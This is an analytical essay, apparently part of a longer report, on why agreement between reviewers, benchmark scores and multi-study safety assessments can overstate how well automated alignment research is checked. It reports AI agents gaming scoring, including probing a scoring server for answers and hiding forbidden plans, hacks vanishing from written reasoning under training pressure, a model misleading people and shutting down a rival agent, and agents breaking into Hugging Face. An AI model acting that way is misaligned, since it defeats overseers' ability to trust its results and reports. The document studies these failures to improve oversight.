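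Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

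Much newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. After the same correction for correlation used for planted flaws, these three leading models from three companies provided only about as much evidence as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of weaker open models was much lower, at 0.07, but the weaker models were only about 66% accurate.

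None of these tests used alignment research. The closest evidence comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, where pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms of a paper, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. This suggests that a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human, although some of the overlap is harmless because two good reviewers should both notice a serious flaw.

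Taking a vote among more AI judges doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was correct 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Statisticians can model shared errors, but they have to assume how judges share them. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites work by Albert and Dodd, who showed that models with different assumptions can fit the same data equally well yet give different estimates of accuracy. More verdicts may not reveal which assumption is correct. Hossain and colleagues instead recommend using a small set of trusted examples with known answers to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared errors. For alignment research, planted flaws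 and settled disputes could supply some of these examples, but not examples of errors that nobody can recognise.

### How disagreement can fall while checking gets worse

An AI reviewer trained to match human verdicts would give the most misleading result, because its training rewards it for repeating people's systematic errors. Training on human approval similarly leaves in place the errors that people miss.

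Suppose people judge 1,000 studies, some sound and some flawed. They wrongly accept 200 flawed studies because of a persuasive but bad inference, and they misjudge 40 of the other 800 (5%) through carelessness. An AI that has learned the usual human verdict will accept the same 200 flawed studies but avoid the careless mistakes. The AI is 80% accurate and the people are 76% accurate, yet they disagree on only 4% of the studies.

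Now suppose the research becomes harder and the number of persuasive bad inferences doubles to 400. People make careless mistakes on 5% of the remaining 600 studies, or 30. Human accuracy falls to 57% and the AI's to 60%, but disagreement falls too, from 4% to 3%. A team that regarded agreement as a sign of quality would think its checking had improved.

Developers can select for agreement with people without deliberately training for it, for example by testing ten AI reviewers and keeping the one that agrees with people most often. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, most evaluations of AI reviewers have measured whether their scores and recommendations match those of human reviewers. An AI reviewer that noticed errors people miss would do worse on such a test than one that missed the same errors.

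Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, explains why a second reviewer may add nothing. Reviewers cannot report an error if they can't tell the flawed study from a sound one, so a second reviewer helps only by distinguishing cases that the existing reviewers cannot. Running the same AI reviewer again does not do this. A pass from reviewers who cannot see a flaw looks the same as a pass from reviewers who looked for it and found nothing.

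Teams can make an AI reviewer less dependent on human opinion by training it on cases with independently verified answers, such as errors that replications later exposed. They can also plant flaws and record which ones the human and the AI both miss. If people miss 40% of planted flaws and the AI misses 30%, 12% would get past both if their errors were independent. If 28% get past both instead, the AI catches few of the flaws that people overlook, and agreement between them is weak evidence that a study is sound.

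### Rising, falling and unexplained disagreement

A rise in disagreement is useful evidence that something has changed, but it doesn't show what. The AI may have become better or worse, people may find the new work harder, or more of the work may be flawed. Disagreement will also rise if an AI reviewer begins to find real errors that people had been missing, even though the team's checking has improved.

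A fall in disagreement between human and AI reviewers is less useful as a warning than a rise, and it is dangerous to treat it as reassurance. It could mean that both reviewers are getting closer to the truth, that the AI has learned to copy people, or that people have begun to copy the AI. If the questions have right answers, a high rate of disagreement at least shows that somebody is making mistakes, but the reviewers could share any number of mistakes even when they rarely disagree.

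Disagreements that people cannot settle are a better warning sign than the overall disagreement rate, because they come much closer to measuring the loss of reliable checking. Suppose a team has 100 disputes each quarter. In spring, several days of further work settle 90 of them, but by winter the same effort settles only 60. The disagreement rate has not changed, but the number of disputes in which nobody can tell who is right has risen from 10 to 40.

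In *TheoPhysEval*, the specialists' original solutions contained errors that the AI, Astra, avoided. The specialists could recognise those errors once they looked for them, so human checking still worked. If they had been unable to decide between their own solutions and Astra's, the disagreement rate would have been the same, but human checking would have failed.

Unexplained disagreement also needs a baseline, since experts leave some disputes unsettled even when no AI is involved. To get one, a team could give the same adjudicators disputes between two human reviewers on similar studies. If the share of disputes left unsettled rises only for those between people and AI, the adjudicators are probably having trouble with the AI's reasoning. If it rises for both kinds, the research itself may have become harder to judge.

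People might also settle disputes wrongly by giving in to whichever side argues better, so a persuasive AI could reduce the number of unsettled disputes without being right. To guard against this, the team should hide from adjudicators which verdict came from the AI, and include some disputes about planted flaws to measure how often adjudicators reach the right answer. A rise in unsettled disputes is a reason to investigate straight away, but a fall is reassuring only if adjudicators have stayed accurate on planted flaws and rechecks of studies where the verdicts agreed find few errors.

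## Evaluations that reach their ceiling while errors remain

A team can avoid some disputes between reviewers by giving research a numerical test. If an agent claims that its training method makes models more honest, the team can train a model with it and score that model on an honesty test, without judging the agent's reasoning. But if a model can score close to the maximum and still behave dishonestly, the team can no longer use a high score to tell sound research from flawed research.

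### What a score near the maximum can mean

An evaluation is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it can't distinguish better models from worse ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used language model benchmarks. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how saturation sped up in mathematics. Models took about three years to pass 90% on a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, but Grok-3 scored 93% on a set of 2025 competition problems as soon as they came out.

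A score near the maximum can mean that the problem is solved, that the test is so easy that even mediocre methods do well, or that somebody has gamed the test by raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Two further tests can help tell these apart.

| Explanation | Test used in the research | New test of the same difficulty | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is solved | High | High | High |
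| The test is too easy | High | High | Low |
| Somebody gamed the test | High | Low | Low |

The explanations can overlap, and the table is only a good guide if the new tests don't share the old one's weaknesses.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple model of how much a question reveals about the best current models:

informativeness = φ(*θ* − *m*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the question's difficulty and *m* is the models' ability. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that all models get right, or all get wrong, can't distinguish between them. The last term, *z*, measures from 0 to 1 how predictable the question has become, for example because it appeared in training data. The first factor reduces the value of easy questions, and the second reduces the value of gamed ones. Esposito and Zhang expect replacement questions to become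 steadily more expensive, since only a few experts can write questions near the models' level.

Even a legitimate perfect score doesn't rule out errors. If a model passes all 200 items on a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail about 15,000 times in a million similar situations.

### Nine agents and one score

The April experiment in which Anthropic's agents outperformed two researchers shows how hard a high score can be to interpret. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, many of them wrong. It stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

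PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the strong model, the student, achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the best possible is 80%, the student gains 15 of the 20 available points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared their own work with that of AI agents on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each given a different starting direction, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.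 Their work cost about $18,000.

The team then applied the agents' best method to two new tasks, adjusting its settings but not the method itself. The method scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems, so nearly all of the gain carried over. It scored 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still double the score of the best human-tuned method. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. That method relied on the strong model's own untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

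The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as a different method, which had scored 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a production model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect their setup was partly responsible for the small improvement, because they asked Sonnet 4 only for a one-letter choice between two replies and did not let it reason first.

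The agents also gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the weak teacher's labels unnecessary. Others trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.

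Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would submit its predictions, change one of them and submit again. If the score rose, the new answer was right. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped this kind of gaming only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

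Wen, Qiu and colleagues withheld test data that was harder or came from other sources, which should have exposed shortcuts. But on mathematics and code, methods that relied on shortcuts scored well on this data too. For example, the most common answer to a competition problem tends to be right in the withheld data as well, so testing on that data can't expose a method that picks the most common answer. The team therefore used the chat task, which was harder to game, for the main search, and recommends testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

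There are good reasons to believe part of the 0.97 result. The researchers detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, the best method worked on mathematics without redesign, and the researchers could still understand the agents' ideas. Checking the methods took them far less time than inventing them would have. But Anthropic notes that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that agents tend to exploit features of the models and datasets they work with.

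### Ten alignment failures

In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents problems closer to everyday alignment research. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time, in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each kind, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks.

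The researchers calculated the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. This makes it harder to win by exploiting a single test.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, so most of these scores were well short of the ceiling. The researchers had also excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model already scored above 90%. They then ran three checks:

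- On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model.
- In conversations run by Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the agents' methods reduced misbehaviour for almost every failure and conversation length.
- The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These checks are stronger than those in April, but some are more independent than others. For power seeking, the withheld test was a set of unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already using. The team also used the withheld tests to choose which leading method to put through the other two checks. The team did not use Petri to make that choice, so its results are better evidence. However, a Claude model ran and graded the Petri conversations, and it may share the agents' blind spots.

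A comparison with 28 human safety researchers needs similar care. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six researchers averaged 20%. The best human proposal did much better than that average, and the agents' best method beat it by only 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. For three of the seven failures they worked on, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities.

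The agents' figure, by contrast, was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would on average be about 8 points too high, even without any cheating.

The check on general abilities was also loose. Researchers rejected a method only if the confidence interval for its model's score lay entirely below the original model's, so a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check ruled out a collapse in ability, but a method could pass it and still make the model noticeably less useful.

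In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check. But the researchers rejected changes that made the model better at recognising tests or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

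Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research, and that they did not test whether the gains survive further training on other tasks. Some failures are so rare or new that no benchmark exists for them, so an agent has no score to improve. These failures could remain even if the model scored 100% on every existing benchmark.

### Cheating that a monitor might miss

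After each run, Claude Opus 4.8 searched the agents' transcripts for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. In some of the others, the agent had copied a benchmark's format into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and the researchers did not report any of them as a method.

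If all 39 cases are genuine, 39 is a lower bound, because the monitor may have missed others. If it caught half of all cheating, there were 78 cases, and if it caught a tenth, there were 390, or 24% of attempts. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its written reasoning. A team could test this by planting transcripts of known cheating, including some in which the reasoning doesn't reveal it, and measuring what share the monitor catches.

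A training run at Google shows why it matters when a model doesn't mention its hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

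If hacks became 26% more common, as the features suggest, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only suspicious words would therefore have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the fall in mentions. It was one small run, and the 26% figure is based on indirect signs, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors so that the models' reasoning stays useful as evidence.

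Anthropic's agents were not being trained during the experiment, so the same process could not have made them hide their cheating while they worked. But a later agent might have learned to hide it in its own training. If the monitor then reported 1% instead of 2.4%, the agents might be cheating less or only mentioning it less.

### Right once and right every time

A high average score can also hide inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

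The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one success within a family was enough, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. So they could answer the questions, but not reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

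If a question counts as passed only when the model answers it correctly on every try, how far the score falls depends on whether the errors are random or always on the same questions. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random will get four tries in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. If it always fails the same 3% of questions and never fails the others, its score stays at 97% however often the testers repeat them.

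The questions do not measure alignment, and they overstate how often models fail at easy tasks because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved visual perception. But the same scoring would suit many safety tests. A model that refuses to help with a dangerous request on 97% of tries will probably help somebody who asks 50 times, unless its failures are limited to a few requests.

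### Proposed repairs

Withheld tests are the most familiar remedy. They work best when they come from a different source than the original test and nobody uses them to choose between methods. Each time a team picks the method with the best withheld score, the team favours methods that happen to suit that test. Chen and colleagues also stored the withheld data where the agents' software could not reach it and never told the agents that it existed.

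Using varied tests during the research can also help. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. Repeating and rewording questions, as Humanity's First Exam does, shows whether a model behaves well consistently or only most of the time.

Another approach uses the old test but looks at how models reached their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* collected newer models' correct solutions to questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. The scores were identical, so they couldn't show which newer model was better. An AI judge compared the solutions in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how the models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using scores alone.

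In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the simple baseline in four of the ten periods tested. It also underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and solved problems in a new way. The method was least reliable when a new kind of model arrived, which is when a team most needs a good estimate. In coding, cybersecurity and science, hiding the models' reasoning made the errors three to four times larger, so the method would also be less accurate if models stopped writing down how they really solved a problem. And it predicts what a model can do, which is easier to check than whether the model is safe.

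Marro and colleagues propose a benchmark for work that people cannot check as a whole. One AI model writes a question and its own answer, and the question enters the benchmark only if the other models find no valid fault in either. A second model then answers the question. The first model can accept this second answer or allege a specific error in it, with evidence that somebody can check separately, such as a counterexample to one step of a proof. A panel of AI judges rules on the allegation, and people decide the cases on which the panel is split, without having to certify the whole answer.

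The team tried this on mathematics with eight models. The rankings were stable, correlated well with ordinary benchmarks, and stayed consistent when weaker AI models took over the human role. But an answer that survives has only been shown to withstand these particular critics.

The method also works only when errors leave checkable evidence. In alignment research, a critic could point to a line of code that reveals a test to the model under study, or to two numbers that contradict each other. A critic who says that a result on small models won't hold for a much larger one has no such evidence, so people would again have to rely on fuzzy judgment.

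### Measuring the score gap

Saturation becomes easier to use as a warning if a team measures the score gap, which is the score on the test used during research minus the score on an independent, harder check:

score gap = research score − independent score

Both scores have to be on the same scale, such as the share of the distance to perfect performance. For the agents' best method in April, the gap was 0.97 − 0.94 = 0.03 on mathematics and 0.97 − 0.47 = 0.50 on code. A team that ran only the mathematics check would have been far too confident.

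A large gap doesn't show what went wrong, since sound methods also score lower on harder tests. A team can look for the cause by moving from the research test to the independent check in stages. The scores below are invented.

| Test | Score | Likely reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Winning run on the research test | 95 | |
| Same method, retrained several times | 90 | The winning run was lucky |
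| New questions of the same difficulty | 78 | The method exploits the original questions |
| Independent, harder check | 60 | The research test was too easy |

Only 12 points of the 35-point total gap suggest gaming or an accidental fit to the test. The last drop could also mean that the method doesn't work in the new setting for ordinary technical reasons, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect happened in their trial on Sonnet 4.

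A team should also measure the gap for methods that people designed. In April, the best human-tuned methods scored about 0.23 on both the chat task and code, so they had almost no gap, while the agents' method had a gap of 0.50. But a score of 0.23 could not fall far, and the agents' method still scored 0.47 on code, about twice as high. The gap measures how misleading the research score is, so a method with a large gap may still be the best one available.

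A change in the gap between the research score and the independent score is a better warning sign than the size of the gap at any one time. If the gap grows from one generation of agents to the next on the same pair of tests, high research scores are becoming weaker evidence of real progress. Small changes are hard to detect. If the research score stays at 95% and the independent score falls from 85% to 80%, the gap widens from 10 to 15 points. To detect that change at 5% significance with 80% power, a team would need about 1,200 questions in each test in each round. That is feasible if a computer can grade the questions, but probably not if an expert needs several hours to check each one.

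The gap can also stay small because a shortcut works on both tests and raises both scores together, as happened with the withheld data for mathematics and code in April. Agents that learn about the independent check can start to optimise for it as well. Teams would therefore have to replace the check periodically and run the old and new versions side by side, so that they don't mistake a change in difficulty for a change in the agents' work.

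Finally, somebody has to know the right answers to the harder check. Nobody yet knows the right answers for predictions about how a future model will behave, so there may be no independent score to subtract.

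## Checking a safety assessment built from many studies

A company deciding whether to release a model usually has to combine dozens of studies, each about one aspect of the model's behaviour, into an overall safety assessment. Reviewers can correctly find every study sound and still accept an assessment that is badly wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues give a hypothetical example of what they call an aggregation-level failure. An agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they are evidence that scheming is very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, the evidence in all of them fails.

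### Ten papers and one theory

An invented example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability (odds of 0.25) that the new model is scheming. Each paper reports a reassuring result. If the theory is right, a scheming model is half as likely as a safe one to produce such a result. If the theory is wrong, both are equally likely to produce it. Each paper correctly states that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong.

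An assessor might treat this as a separate 10% chance for each paper:

odds of scheming = 0.25 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006

But there is only one theory, and it is right or wrong for all ten papers together:

odds of scheming = 0.25 × (0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.025

The probability of scheming is therefore about 2.5%, not 0.06%. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would lower it only to 2.4%. A reviewer who reads the papers one at a time won't find anything to object to, because none of them contains a mistake.

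Bowkis and colleagues list three reasons why errors in different studies may be correlated. Copies of an agent share weights, training data and reward signals. Human reviewers share biases. The studies share methods and concepts. The last two problems also affect research done by people. Automation adds the first, and it produces many more studies that could have hidden connections.

### How much fifty studies are worth

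Suppose that *n* studies estimate the same quantity equally well, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The correction for correlation that applies to planted flaws and AI judges applies here too, so the studies carry the weight of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 50 studies and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of studies is 50/10.8, or about 4.6. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so adding more studies at this correlation cannot raise it above five.

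| Correlation between studies | 10 studies | 50 studies | 1,000 studies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Using more varied methods helps much more than adding similar studies. If the 50 studies came from five unrelated methods, with ten studies each and a correlation of 0.2 only within each method, they would provide as much evidence as about 18 independent studies instead of 4.6. Agents can easily run another thousand experiments of a familiar kind, but these add very little unless they could go wrong for different reasons than the existing ones.

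The formula uses a single correlation for every pair of studies, so it can miss more complicated connections. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can be connected even when no two of them are correlated. For example, three studies might each have a 50% chance of being wrong, with the number of wrong ones always odd. Any two of them are uncorrelated, so the formula counts them as three independent studies. Yet all three are wrong 25% of the time, twice as often as if they were independent, and at least one is always wrong.

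The correlation can also change suddenly. A new model might learn gradient hacking, which means behaving during training in ways that control how training changes it. Every paper that assumed this was impossible would then fail at the same time, even if the papers had seemed independent with earlier models.

### Choosing the correlation

Somebody has to judge how large *r* is, and that judgment is imprecise. A reviewer who thinks the correlation is 0.05 will count 50 studies as 14.5 independent ones, while a reviewer who thinks it is 0.2 will count them as 4.6. Some connections are obvious, such as two papers that use the same technique for reading a model's internal states. To measure the rest, a team would need many past studies whose errors are now known. The correlation of 0.56 between the errors of leading AI judges came from comparing chatbot responses, so it can't simply be applied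 to alignment studies.

An assessor could avoid much of the problem by relying on a few key papers, which have fewer possible connections between them. But if an agent chooses them from a large collection, people have to trust its judgment about which papers matter.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose that an agent periodically produce a small set of new studies that capture the lessons of the whole collection. Testers would score the set by how well a second agent could use it to predict the original studies' conclusions. People could check a handful of studies more carefully than hundreds. However, if the original studies share a false assumption, a set that repeats the assumption will probably score better than one that corrects it.

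Another approach is to split a hard question into easier parts that people can judge. In AI debate, for example, two systems argue and a person may only have to rule on one disputed point. This works well when the parts form a deductive argument. In a safety assessment, however, each part yields a probability, and Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine correlated probabilities. Some engineers propose Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how each piece of evidence depends on the others. Reviewers can dispute specific connections in such a diagram, but it will leave out any connection that nobody has thought of.

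### A conclusion accepted on other evidence

Outside reviewers have examined several real assessments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in May. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

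Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

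Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but warned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a "no".

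A survey of sixteen colleagues who use the same model for similar work does not provide sixteen independent opinions. If the errors in their answers had a correlation of 0.2, the survey would be only as informative as four independent opinions.

METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but a model could speed up research dangerously while people still set its direction. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

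METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer, and dropped that objection from an updated version of its review. Anthropic had already written that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous". Its next report, in August, also tested how well models could substitute for its researchers, which gave the company evidence besides staff opinion. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses this test.

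### Low risk because of limited ability

The August report also covered misalignment in Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable, unreleased model. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In tests, Mythos 5 had misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents the case for this rating as eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

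Four such arguments can justify "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. But at least two of them, the good record of earlier models and the good test results, would be less reassuring if a model could hide its misalignment. With a correlation of 0.5, the four arguments would provide only as much support as 1.6 independent ones. Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight undetected. It lists the possibility that it is wrong about this among the report's limitations.

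In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

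A model with limited abilities may be unable to cause a catastrophe whatever its aims are. The low risk is therefore little evidence of whether the alignment research succeeded, and limited abilities will provide less reason for confidence as models improve. In March, METR (2026) questioned how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

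The October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The company has since offered outside reviewers more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an announcement on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto their published risk analysis.

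### More access and the same difficulty

In November, after a separate project that began before the October announcement, METR published a more thorough investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI would speed up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviews. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

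METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had by 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low. Anthropic had concluded in August that the models had not crossed the threshold, but METR thought it plausible that they already had.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both the investigators and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. So even specialists with good access can have trouble combining evidence, and the speed of research is probably easier to measure than whether a model is safe.

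People outside Anthropic can't easily check how METR weighed the evidence, because the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster.

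Outside reviewers can also share the assumptions of the people they review. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent, and quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Its criticisms of Anthropic show that it is willing to object when it sees a problem, but they can't show whether the two groups overlook the same problems. A second review is worth less if they do.

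There can also be too much evidence for reviewers to check themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and two METR staff and another researcher investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Reviewers who rely on the same kind of agent that produced the research may add another source of correlated error.

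### Warning signs in whole assessments

It is a reason for concern when reviewers accept a conclusion but not the argument for it, as METR did in May and, to a large extent, in October. Both reviews show that the evidence was weak, but they don't show that people had lost the ability to judge it. METR noticed one miscounted answer out of 16 and could explain what was wrong with the survey. If reviewers could no longer see such problems, they might accept the argument too, and this warning sign would disappear.

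A team could test its reviewers by planting a flaw in the assessment. For example, testers could add ten studies that reanalyse data already in the assessment, without pointing out the overlap. Reviewers who then become much more confident have counted the same evidence again. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can make good predictions about sets of related events, and human reviewers could take the same test. Because the outcomes are known, the test would measure how well reviewers combine evidence, separately from the quality of any particular assessment.

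Another warning sign is reliance on staff opinion where no adequate tests remain, which METR observed in the February report. This may become more common, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The use of an opinion survey shows that better evidence is missing, and the survey doesn't establish whether the employees are good judges. METR recommended letting employees give any percentage, or at least offering an option below 1%. If employees also forecast specific events, a team could later check whether events they considered 5% likely happened about 5% of the time.

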